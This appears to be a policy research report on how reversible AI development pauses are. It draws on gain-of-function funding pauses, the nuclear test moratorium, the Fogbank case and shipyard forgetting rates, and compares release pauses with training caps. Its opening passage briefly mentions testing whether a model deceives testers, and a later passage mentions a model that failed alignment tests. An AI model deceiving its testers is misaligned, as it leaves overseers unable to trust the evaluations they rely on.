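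Both kinds of learning probably occur. A lab can find out during a release pause whether its model deceives testers, but it would learn much less about what millions of users might do with it. A limited release could provide some of that information and still be fairly easy to withdraw. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly argues that companies adopting AI keep their options open by waiting but build no capability, whereas they can learn from a pilot without fully committing.

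### Buying back time

A cold restart is usually slower, and the $90 million in the break-even example leaves out the cost of that delay. If the restart takes three months longer and each month of delay costs the lab $10 million, letting go costs $120 million in total and the break-even length rises to 24 months. The lab could spend more to shorten the delay, but each additional month saved tends to cost more than the last.

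In Gan's scenario, a lab that quadruples its research compute only doubles its research speed, so finishing a project in half the time doubles the total compute cost. For example, a project that takes six months on compute costing $40 million a month would cost $240 million in all. Finishing it in three months would cost $160 million a month, or $480 million in all.

As a lab's compute grows, catching up takes a smaller share of it. In Gan's scenario, a lab working at full speed takes 18 months to reach the final milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The lab normally spends half its compute on making models more capable, and its total compute quadruples each year. If it starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of its compute to follow the original path a year behind schedule. Solving Gan's equations for larger shares shows how much of that year the lab could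 recover.

| Share of compute spent on capability research | Delay at the final milestone |
|---|---|
| One eighth | 12 months |
| One half | About 5 months |
| All of it | Between 2 and 3 months |

Even a lab that turned away every customer and stopped all its safety research would finish more than two months late. It could make up the rest of the year largely because its compute grew during the stop. If its compute had stayed flat for that year and then resumed its usual growth, the lab would need its normal half of compute just to finish 12 months late. As with Gan's dates for agreements, the pattern is more trustworthy than the numbers.

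Spending more money hardly shortens some delays. In the earlier example of a lab restarting after a training cap, getting the chips five weeks sooner saved only two weeks, because the engineers weren't ready. Very large orders for compute also take longer to fill. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to invest and the working hardware. Extrapolating from OpenAI's growth would give a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would push it back to about 2035. A lab that only wants its old capacity back would avoid most of this extra wait, but one that wants to catch up with rivals who kept building has to place a larger order and would probably wait longer.

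## When does restoring depend on other parties?

Money can't speed up every step of a restart, because some decisions belong to people outside the lab. Those people may have to agree to the restart, supply the lab or buy from it. The restart may also depend on rivals having held back from taking the lab's place.

| What restoring needs | What an actor can check in advance | What can secure it |
|---|---|---|
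| Consent: a regulator, legislature or treaty partner agrees | Who has to agree, and by what procedure | Law, if it sets an end date or a deadline for the decision |
| Supply: a vendor still has capacity | Order books, contracts and the number of other vendors | Mostly money |
| Custom: buyers come back | How long their contracts with competitors run | Money in part, through discounts; law rarely |
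| Forbearance: a rival has not moved in | The rival's present position, but not its plans | A binding agreement made beforehand; afterwards, neither money nor law reliably |

A lab's lawyers can list in advance every agency that has to consent, but it is hard to predict whether they will agree, because the officials who will decide may not be in office yet.

Supply is usually easier to secure. A lab can reserve chips or a grid connection before it stops, or outbid other customers later, unless the only vendor has closed. An outside party can also make restoring easier. Participants at a 2024 Wilton Park conference asked whether a state that works with others on nuclear weapons has really disarmed if its partners have not. Similarly, a lab under a training cap could restart quickly if its cloud provider had kept a suitable cluster running for other customers.

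### Why a refusal is not just a long delay

If a regulator takes nine months to approve a restart, the lab can include that time in its critical path calculation, but it has no figure to include if the regulator refuses.

Suppose an approval takes three months when it comes, but there is a 20% chance that it never comes. The median wait is three months, but the average is infinite because it includes the cases where approval never comes. A planner therefore needs to know both the chance of restoring at all (80%) and how long it takes if approval is granted (three months).

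Most refusals may be temporary, since governments lose elections and treaty partners change their minds. If a regulator that has refused has a one-in-ten chance of relenting each year, the lab will wait ten years on average. Dependence then becomes a delay, but the lab can't shorten it by spending more or working harder. After five years of refusals, the expected wait is still another ten years, and few companies would keep a training team ready for that long.

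The same Wilton Park conference proposed research on the difference between things that cannot be reversed and things that could be reversed but are not. A restart blocked only because someone refuses to allow it belongs in the second group.

### A simple measure

A planner can list the steps in a restart, count how many of them other parties control, and estimate the chance that each party refuses. For example, suppose a restart has nine steps, and three of them are approvals from separate bodies. Outsiders then control a third of the steps. If each body has an 80% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is

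0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. Each approval looks likely, but the restart is close to a coin toss. With six such approvals the chance would be 26%. In general, if party *i* refuses with probability *r*ᵢ, the chance of getting every consent is the product of all the terms (1 − *r*ᵢ).

The share of steps that depend on outside parties is a poor guide to whether a restart will succeed unless we also know how likely those parties are to refuse. A restart with ten outside steps, each with a 1% risk of refusal, succeeds about 90% of the time, while a restart with one outside step and a 50% risk of refusal succeeds half the time.

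The 51% also depends on the three bodies deciding independently, and they probably wouldn't. If all three would refuse in the same circumstances, such as after a change of government, the chance of getting every consent is 80%. If no two would ever refuse together, it is 40%. A planner who knows only each body's individual odds can therefore put the chance no more precisely than between 40% and 80%.

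The lab's odds improve if it can ask each body a second time. With an 80% chance of success on each request, each body has a 96% chance of eventually agreeing, and there is an 88% chance that all three do. Combining the three approvals into one joint decision might also help. Having alternatives helps most with supply. If a lab can use either of two vendors, each with an 80% chance of having capacity, it has a 96% chance of finding chips. The chance of getting approval from two regulators, each 80% likely to agree, is only 64% because the lab needs both.

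### A stop the researchers chose themselves

A company that pauses voluntarily can usually lift the pause without anyone's permission. Restarting the work still depends on suppliers, customers and rivals, and officials may attach conditions during the pause.

Something like this happened to virologists studying H5N1 bird flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands had each made strains that could spread between ferrets through the air. In January 2012, researchers in the field agreed to suspend such work for 60 days to allow time for discussion, but the suspension lasted just over a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. The 40 scientists who ended it said they would resume only in countries with clear safety rules, which the United States did not yet have.

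Both men had joined the voluntary stop and signed the statement ending it, and both had received US government funding for the original experiments. Fouchier could turn to Dutch funding, and WFIT (2013) reported that by February 2013 he had restarted with money from another source. Kawaoka had no such alternative and had to wait for the US rules.

### A stop the government imposed

In October 2014, the US government paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which make a pathogen more contagious or more harmful. The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It would last until officials adopted a new policy for such research (U.S. Government, 2014). They expected this to take about nine months and aimed to finish in under a year.

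The US government took 38 months to lift its pause on funding gain-of-function research. Its advisory board completed its recommendations in June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS, the US health department, explained that departments adopting it would satisfy the condition for lifting the pause. HHS issued its own review framework on December 19, 2017. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this work, lifted the pause the same day, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The pause had no deadline, and the labs could do nothing themselves to meet the condition for ending it.

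Under an exception clause, however, an agency head could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Of the 21 projects that the pause stopped, 10 eventually got funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Nearly half the projects therefore did not need the government to lift the pause.

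After the funding pause was lifted, each of the other projects still had to pass the new review, which had eight criteria, including that no safer method could answer the question equally well. Kawaoka's lab waited more than another year for its money (Cushman, 2019, *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study Isn't Going Away*). An AI lab could face the same problem if a government replaced a general pause on releases with licenses for individual models.

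KPBS (2017) reported that, as the pause dragged on, some scientists also wondered whether foreign labs outside the funding restrictions would hold off on the research or end up doing it themselves. If the foreign labs had gone ahead, they could have published the experiments before American labs were allowed to resume.

A later pause on the same kind of research shows that waiting for another party's decision can end in a refusal. In May 2025, an executive order called for a new suspension of federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The office missed the deadline (Reason, 2025). The policy appeared in July 2026, almost 15 months after the order,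 and prohibits federal support for any research that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function work.

Projects that officials had flagged as possible cases were to stay suspended until agencies had written guidance and set up an independent review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Some of these projects may fall outside the definition and go ahead. The rest would not resume, so a lab that had budgeted for a delay of four months, or even 15, would not be prepared.

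These pauses were executive decisions about funding. A statute is normally harder to undo, because in the United States both chambers of Congress must vote to repeal it and the president must sign the repeal, unless Congress can override a veto. However, party loyalty makes these three consents far from independent.

If a restraint has an expiry date, politicians must act to keep it rather than to remove it. Suppose a law lapses after two years unless all three parties renew it, and each would independently renew it with a probability of 80%. The restraint then ends 49% of the time without anyone having to vote to end it, even though the politicians are no more favorable to AI development than before.

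### A stop agreed between states

When states restrain themselves together, each can often leave without the others' permission. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 was an informal arrangement of this kind. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop US tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The US suspension and talks on a permanent ban both began on October 31.

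The Soviet Union kept testing for several days after the talks began. Eisenhower (1958) said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons by the Soviet Union* that this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension for the time being. The suspension formally expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium on Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the country was free to resume testing, and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue in the meantime.

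For the next 20 months the United States needed nobody's consent to test, but it did not do so. The obstacle was political, and much of it lay in how other countries would react. The Soviet government had said it would not resume until somebody else did, so the United States would take the propaganda loss if it went first, as Time magazine noted. In 1961 the military chiefs urged a return to testing, while President Kennedy and his secretary of state had misgivings, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

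The Soviet Union removed that obstacle when it announced on August 30, 1961 that it would resume testing. It resumed on September 1, according to Burr and Montford. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. Kennedy spent months deciding, and in early March 1962 the atmospheric tests still would not be ready for nearly two months, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past.

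By then the Soviet Union had carried out some 50 tests. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviets were catching up in many areas, which weighed heavily in the US decision, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*. The United States had resumed testing within weeks or months, depending on the type of test, but part of its lead had depended on the Soviet Union not testing either.

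Later agreements included formal withdrawal clauses with notice periods. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty require three months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six, so the US withdrawal announced in December 2001 took effect in June 2002. The departing state decides whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving, and the others can protest but not veto. Because the state has to wait for a known period rather than seek consent it might not get, a planner can add that period to the time to restore.

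A notice period protects the other parties only if the departing state can't use it up in advance. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and argued in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Secret preparation is a more general problem. The Soviet Union could hardly have organized its 1961 nuclear test series in the two days between the announcement and the first test. By early 1962 Kennedy wanted any new agreement to include inspections for test preparations as well as monitors to detect tests.

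An AI agreement could let the parties end it together or let one country withdraw alone, and each exit would depend on other parties in a different way. Barnett and Scher favor a global halt that lasts until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. To end such a halt together, the parties would have to agree that the evidence was good enough, and any government that wanted more time could hold out. A withdrawal clause would let a single country leave after a few months' notice, but its departure would probably release its rivals as well, so it would regain permission to develop AI in a world where nobody else was holding back.

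## How fast does practical know-how decay when work stops?

Even if a lab has every consent it needs to restart, it can use only the skills its staff still have. How much skill they lose during a stop depends partly on how much of their know-how was written down.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, so others can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge is ability that people haven't put into words, and perhaps can't. The usual example, which MacKenzie (1996) uses in *Knowing Machines*, is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but hardly anyone can explain how, and children learn by trying and falling off. Textbooks preserve explicit knowledge for as long as someone keeps them, but tacit knowledge fades when people stop practicing and can die out if they have no apprentices.

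Records can't fully replace practical know-how because the people who write them leave out what every colleague already knows. At US nuclear weapons plants, according to one account that MacKenzie quotes, even the most complete specifications relied on workers' common knowledge, and writing everything down would have been an endless task. In one process, workers judged by eye whether a metal surface was clean enough because no instrument did it as well.

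### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In a 1995 study reprinted in MacKenzie's book, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenge the common view that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. They argue that if nobody designed or built the weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit part of the knowledge could vanish. A country could still make the bomb again, but it would have to reinvent much of it instead of copying old plans.

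They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two US design centers. Designers there used huge computer programs to predict explosions, but one said the programs explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield came within 25% of it. Experienced designers relied on judgment for what the programs missed, such as a feel for which parts of a program to trust or whether a scratched component would still work. One of them tried to write this judgment down in a classified textbook but couldn't.

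New weapons designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the country had only about 50 to 70 good ones, according to differing estimates. A government that lost such a group could hire physicists quickly, but training them as weapons designers would presumably take years, however much it paid.

The Soviet atomic bomb project offers some evidence that a detailed design cannot fully replace practical skill. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. But producing plutonium in a country devastated by war also took a massive effort, so it is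 unclear how much of the delay came from missing skills.

Livermore had no such shortage. When it opened in 1952, its staff could read the data and diagrams from Los Alamos. Even so, its first two bombs fizzled, one so badly that it left its tower standing, and its first successful test came only in March 1955. This was partly because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs.

Other evidence suggests that practical know-how matters less. Every nuclear weapons program outside the United States seems to have succeeded in its first test, although most had little personal contact with earlier programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem, and also that their interviewees had reasons to exaggerate. Some of the people who testified to the importance of judgment were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. American designers also worked mostly on compact, highly tuned weapons,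 whereas simpler and heavier ones leave more room for error.

The two authors give three further reasons for caution. People rebuilding a weapon would know it can be done, they might find the relevant skills outside the old weapons programs, and they might get by with a cruder method. All three seem to apply even more strongly to AI. A lab that has forgotten how to train a frontier model would still know that such models exist, and it could hire people who still train them unless every developer had stopped at the same time.

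The weapons laboratories had already been through one pause, the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Some older interviewees remembered that designers relied on their computer programs more and trusted them more during those years, especially as senior staff left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated how aging affected their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. Staff at a paused AI lab could likewise grow more confident while losing touch with how training works in practice, so asking them whether they were still ready to train a frontier model could give false reassurance.

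### Weak and strong decline

A program can also lose its people because they no longer see a reason to stay. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a nuclear weapons program as a system with four kinds of elements:

- materials, such as plants and tools
- competencies, meaning skills and know-how
- meanings, such as shared beliefs about why the work matters
- institutions, meaning organizations and established ways of working

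The first three come from earlier research on how social practices form and break up, and Ritchie added institutions. He also borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but everything needed to start again still exists. In strong decline, the elements are gone, for example because the equipment was lost and the people who could run it have retired or died.

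A lab that stops training for two months but keeps its chips and its team is in weak decline. It is in strong decline when the stop lasts five years, its chips go to other companies and its engineers take up other careers, even if it still has all its code.

Ritchie's account of the US nuclear weapons program in the 1990s shows how a program can decline without anyone deciding to dismantle it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, nuclear weapons mattered less to national security and senior officials lost interest. Nuclear work became a poor career choice in the armed services, and the program struggled to recruit and keep experts. Safety and environmental problems forced factories to close. The closure of Rocky Flats, for instance, ended production of one type of warhead, and officials estimated that moving the plant's capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years. The government eventually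 spent heavily to stop the decline.

An AI pause could have a similar effect on motivation. If researchers came to believe that frontier training was reckless or had no future, some would leave even if the lab kept paying them. A lab that described its pause as a short delay would probably keep more of them.

Ritchie's other example is the end of US nuclear testing in 1992. From 1993, a presidential directive required the government to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. The laboratories assigned staff to the task, held exercises and kept a list of retired experts to call on. But a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline because the test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. The report quoted a retired Los Alamos official, John Hopkins,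 who said the testing process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed."

That judgment is a forecast, since nobody had tried a restart. In 1961, by contrast, the United States tested underground two weeks after the Soviet Union broke the earlier moratorium. That moratorium had lasted less than three years, so most of the people who had run the earlier tests were presumably still working. By 2021 the gap was 29 years, longer than many careers. Exercises and a list of retirees apparently slowed the loss of know-how but didn't prevent it.

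### Remaking Fogbank

The United States had to recover a lost manufacturing process when it refurbished the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The warhead contains a material code-named Fogbank, which the government had last made in the 1980s. When the refurbishment began in 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The agency had kept few records, almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the congressional audit office.

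NNSA saw the danger early and planned to practice at the pilot plant, open a new factory in March 2005 and use the next two years to relearn the process. But it cut short the work at the pilot plant to fund other programs, and the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

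NNSA spent $69 million on the trouble:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop a substitute material
- $24 million to keep the plant that assembles the warheads on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice

The largest item therefore went to keeping a plant ready even though it had lost no know-how. Its technicians would have lost practice too if NNSA had let them go while they waited for Fogbank.

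Writers disagree about how much of this was due to lost know-how. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the audit as showing that bad planning and management were at least as much to blame as the lack of a trained workforce. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that NNSA only had to give the work some priority. In answers that the Center published, NNSA says retirements complicated the restart but describes the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original.

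The dates help separate the two causes. NNSA originally allowed two and a half years between opening the factory and finishing the first warhead, and that is about how long it took. GAO points out that the extra year matches the factory's late opening. So poor management probably explains most of the slip, while the lost know-how explains why the schedule needed so much time for relearning. For estimating the effect of forgetting, the relevant figure from Fogbank is the two and a half years. Even that is an upper limit, because a new factory needs some time to start up even when its staff know the process.

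### Rates of forgetting

Fogbank is a single case and gives no rate of decay. Economists have estimated rates from wartime shipyards that built large numbers of nearly identical cargo ships, called Liberty ships. The yards needed far less labor per ship as they gained experience. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that this knowledge decayed quickly, so the total number of ships a yard had built overstated its remaining know-how.

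One estimate puts the loss of practical know-how at 15% to 25% a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post on research into this decay. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used records from the National Archives and found much lower rates, which the post gives as 3% to 6% a month.

If a yard loses a share *d* of its knowledge each month, the share left after *t* months is (1 − *d*)^*t*. The half-life, meaning the time until half is left, is

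ln 2 / −ln(1 − *d*).

At a loss of 6% a month, half the know-how would be gone in about 11 months (0.693 / 0.062). The table also shows how much would be left after a year and after six weeks, which is the minimum length of Anthropic's current training delay.

| Monthly loss | Half-life | Left after six weeks | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 months | 96% | 69% |
| 6% | 11 months | 92% | 48% |
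| 15% | 4 months | 80% | 14% |
| 25% | 2.4 months | 67% | 3% |

The blog post concludes from Thompson's rates that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6%, but at 3% it would take nearly two years. The longest half-life implied by the estimates is more than nine times the shortest, even though both come from the same industry during the same war.

"Knowledge" here means a stock of production experience. If each doubling of experience cuts the labor per ship by a fifth, losing half the stock raises the labor per ship by a quarter, since 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. A yard that started again would build more slowly at first and recover as it completed more ships.

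Even the shipyard figures are uncertain. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that at one of the largest yards, much of the apparent learning coincided with more machinery and worse quality, including ships more likely to develop dangerous fractures. If some of the gains weren't learning, a later drop in productivity may not be forgetting either. Argote and her colleagues also found no significant effect from hiring and firing, so it isn't clear that the knowledge left with the workers. Later studies cover other settings, such as aircraft production in Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), and some factories show no measurable forgetting.

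There are further reasons not to apply these rates to AI. The researchers inferred them from monthly output at working shipyards, whereas a paused lab stops a particular activity altogether. The yards also repeated the same job many times, while a frontier lab does only a few very large training runs, each somewhat different from the last. Its staff would have to learn new methods for the next run even without a pause, so some of what they forget during a long pause would have become useless anyway. However, they would also miss the new skills their rivals were acquiring.

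An AI lab also keeps much better records than a wartime shipyard did. It can store the exact code, data and settings of a training run, along with measurements from every stage. These records contain what engineers did, but often not why they did it or which warning signs they decided to ignore. Know-how in AI could decay more slowly or more quickly than in any case in the table, and a lab would learn more than the table can show by timing its own staff on a practice run after a few months away.

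### What is tacit in frontier AI

Running a very large training job probably requires the most tacit knowledge. When chips fail during the run or the model's error rate suddenly jumps, engineers have to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy or change the settings. Waiting or going back unnecessarily can waste days of expensive computing. Engineers can practice some of this on small runs, but other problems appear only at full scale, and a cap on large runs would prevent engineers from practicing on those.

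Judging experiments, which AI researchers call research taste, is another skill that is hard to write down. Researchers have more ideas than they have compute to test, and they need to guess which small-scale results will hold up in a larger model. This skill resembles the weapons designers' feel for which parts of a program to trust, and people improve at both by making predictions and seeing the results. If a pause allows small experiments to continue, researchers can keep practicing, but they can't test their predictions about large models.

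Teams also know things that no member knows alone. At the weapons laboratories, younger designers took their results to senior colleagues who had seen similar designs succeed or fail, and every design went through intensive review before production. Staff at an AI lab similarly need to know whom to call when a run goes wrong at night and whose doubts to take seriously. A team that loses a third of its members may lose more than a third of its ability, because the remaining people have to work out new routines.

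### Reassigned staff and departed staff

A lab can limit these losses by moving people to other work inside the company. Anthropic is reassigning more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work from pretraining, reinforcement learning (a form of post-training in which a model learns from rewards) and inference (running finished models). Rojas reports that the company had already moved dozens of others from the same teams indefinitely.

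These employees can still answer questions, and the company can call them back within days. They keep using many of the same tools, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research lets colleagues who stayed keep some skills in practice. Over six weeks the loss is probably small. It would be larger for people who moved indefinitely, since they will build new careers in safety work and may not want to return. Being able to reach them may not be enough, since the list of retired nuclear testers preserved access to experts whose knowledge was fading.

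When people leave a lab for a rival, the rival gains the ability that the lab loses, and this can happen very quickly. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, announced her departure on July 27, 2026. Two days later, she was reported to have joined OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. She was the fourth co-founder the startup had lost within a year.

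Colleagues may also follow one another to a new employer. John Jumper, who led Google's work on the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers then joined him there. A group that moves together can keep its working habits, which are normally the hardest part of a team's knowledge to transfer.

These examples don't show how often people leave, or whether a pause makes them more likely to. 新智元 also reports that Amodei warned Anthropic's staff that a growing number of people were joining for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, a pause that reduced the value of their shares could lead some of them to leave, while colleagues who joined for the mission might be more willing to stay.

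Where engineers go when they stop working on frontier training affects how easily a lab can recover. Suppose a lab and its rival each have 20 engineers who can run a frontier training job. If the lab moves five of them to safety work, it has 15 to the rival's 20 but can return to 20 in a week. If the five retire, the gap is the same, but the lab has to train replacements. If they join the rival, the lab has 15 to the rival's 25, and hiring five engineers from elsewhere would restore its original capacity but still leave it five behind.

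### Can AI models keep the know-how?

Shipyards and weapons laboratories could preserve a skill only by writing it down or keeping someone who had it. AI labs may also be able to preserve skills in their models. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models have gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

AI systems are also doing a growing share of research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. When they fit their forecasting model to that figure, it typically implies that AI systems already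 had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. They inferred this from the pace of progress rather than testing taste directly, and METR's own range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3.

If models can do this work, a lab can preserve much of its ability by keeping the weights, because a saved model doesn't lose skills the way a team does when people retire, join competitors or get out of practice. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to capturing human knowledge in machines, which made sense when programmers had to spell out the rules. Today's models learn from examples, so they can pick up skills that nobody has put into words. But they can learn only from what the lab gives them, so a conversation about why a training run was failing won't help a future model unless someone recorded it.

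People may lose the skills they hand over to automated systems. In an essay on accidents with computerized systems, MacKenzie discusses how crews on traditional ships and aircraft had to make sense of incoming information themselves, which gave them an understanding that operators of automated systems may lack. Pilots who have watched their equipment work perfectly for thousands of hours may stop checking it. An engineer who has always let a model diagnose failed training runs may likewise be unable to tell when its diagnosis is wrong.

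A pause could make this worse because labs could no longer check predictions against new results. Weapons designers used the results of each nuclear test to correct their programs, and during the moratorium they had no new ones. Under a cap, a model's advice on very large training runs would also go untested. It might be right about everything the lab had tried before and wrong about the next scale up, and nobody would find out until the restart. The comparison with weapons designers and pilots is only suggestive, though, because it doesn't show how much skill AI researchers lose when models do more of their work.

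The two effects can also occur together. A lab might resume faster than it could have with people alone, then take longer to recover from the first failure that its models can't diagnose. To prepare for this, its engineers could regularly work through old failures without AI help, similar to the exercises the nuclear laboratories ran. Any estimate of what it takes to stay ready should include the time this would take from other work.

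Labs that store know-how in their most capable models would lose it at once if a restraint required them to delete those models. A rule against using recent models for AI research would make the know-how stored in them unavailable while the rule lasted. Weights are also easier to steal than a team's experience. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company soon trains an AI able to replace the best human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights.

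The forecasters all expect such a system to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company would then prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the best humans without AI. A lab that paused after that point could restart quickly even if it had lost many of its researchers, as long as it kept the models and the compute to run them. If it paused earlier, it would depend much more on keeping its people.

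## How reversible are release pauses and training caps?

A release pause leaves a lab's models, chips and staff in place, so the lab can undo it by opening access to a model that already exists. A training cap is harder to undo, because the lab still has to train the model it would otherwise have had.

### Holding back a finished model

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. It did so because of problems with its misuse classifiers, programs meant to detect attempts to use a model for harm. Amodei wrote that the classifiers fell short of the standard that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened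 its monitoring.

Amodei announced a training delay in the same essay as the release pause, and news reports often confused the two. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause on general release in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but Nolan (2026) used similar words for the training delay in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The training delay runs until January at the earliest, while the release pause has no set end date and lasts until the classifiers are good enough.

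After that, the lab only has to test the model together with the new classifiers, set aside enough chips to serve customers, and open access. This would probably take days or weeks, because none of it needs a new training run.

A government-ordered stop in 2023 ended about as quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after making changes that included clearer privacy information and an age check. The block covered an existing product in one country, so it is only a partial example of a release pause. OpenAI was still running the same service everywhere else and had nothing to rebuild, so it presumably spent the four weeks agreeing on the regulator's conditions and meeting them.

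If a lab holds a model back long enough, the lab may no longer want to release it. Suppose a lab launches a model every six months and stops selling each one when the next arrives. If it holds one back for six weeks and launches the next on schedule, the delayed model is on sale for 20 weeks instead of 26. If it holds the model back for six months, the successor is ready and releasing the old model would be pointless.

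Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Verbruggen counts a replacement if it does the same job, and by that standard OpenAI restored what it gave up about a month late. If only GPT-6.1 Astra itself counts, OpenAI never restored it. The replacement came quickly because OpenAI had kept developing models. A lab that had also stopped training would have had no successor to release.

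How quickly customers return is less predictable. A business that sends its requests to a lab's servers can often switch to a competitor with modest effort, and switch back as easily if the held model turns out to be better. A business that has signed a two-year contract with a competitor or rebuilt its software around a competitor's model will be slower to return. In either case, the lab may have to offer discounts.

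The lab also misses what it would have learned from users. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a GPT-4-era post, lists user data, revenue, investment and the ability to attract talent among the things that help a lab make further progress. It also points out that a lab that stops deploying models but keeps training them can still learn how to build more powerful ones.

Training continues during a release pause, so the gap between the lab's own models and those available to the public can widen. If the lab finishes two more models while withholding the first, it might skip straight to the third when the pause ends. Outsiders would then get three models' worth of progress at once and have less time to adapt.

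The ratings below are judgments. They are for a pause of a few months, which counts as reversed when a frontier model is on general sale again.

| Dimension | Difficulty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore | Low | The model or a successor is ready, leaving days or weeks of work |
| Cost to restore | Low | Final tests, plus discounts to win back customers |
| Third-party dependence | Low to moderate if voluntary, high if a regulator has to approve | Customers may have signed elsewhere, and a regulator may refuse |
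| Decay of tacit capacity | Very low | Staff keep training and running models, and lose only practice at serving the newest ones |

These ratings don't account for a lab's position relative to its competitors. They would also be worse for a pause that lasted years, since a lab without income from new models might have to cut its research.

### Four kinds of limit on training

People use "training cap" for rules that work quite differently:

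- A postponed run starts later than planned, while other research continues.
- A ceiling on run size forbids any single training run above a set amount of compute.
- A cap on research compute limits the share of a company's chips that it may use to make models more capable, however it divides them among runs.
- A waiting period lets a company train a model but forbids using it for research on later models until a set time has passed.

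Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and no safety incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company can extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles Amodei wants Congress to enact, but for now the company can end the delay without anyone's permission.

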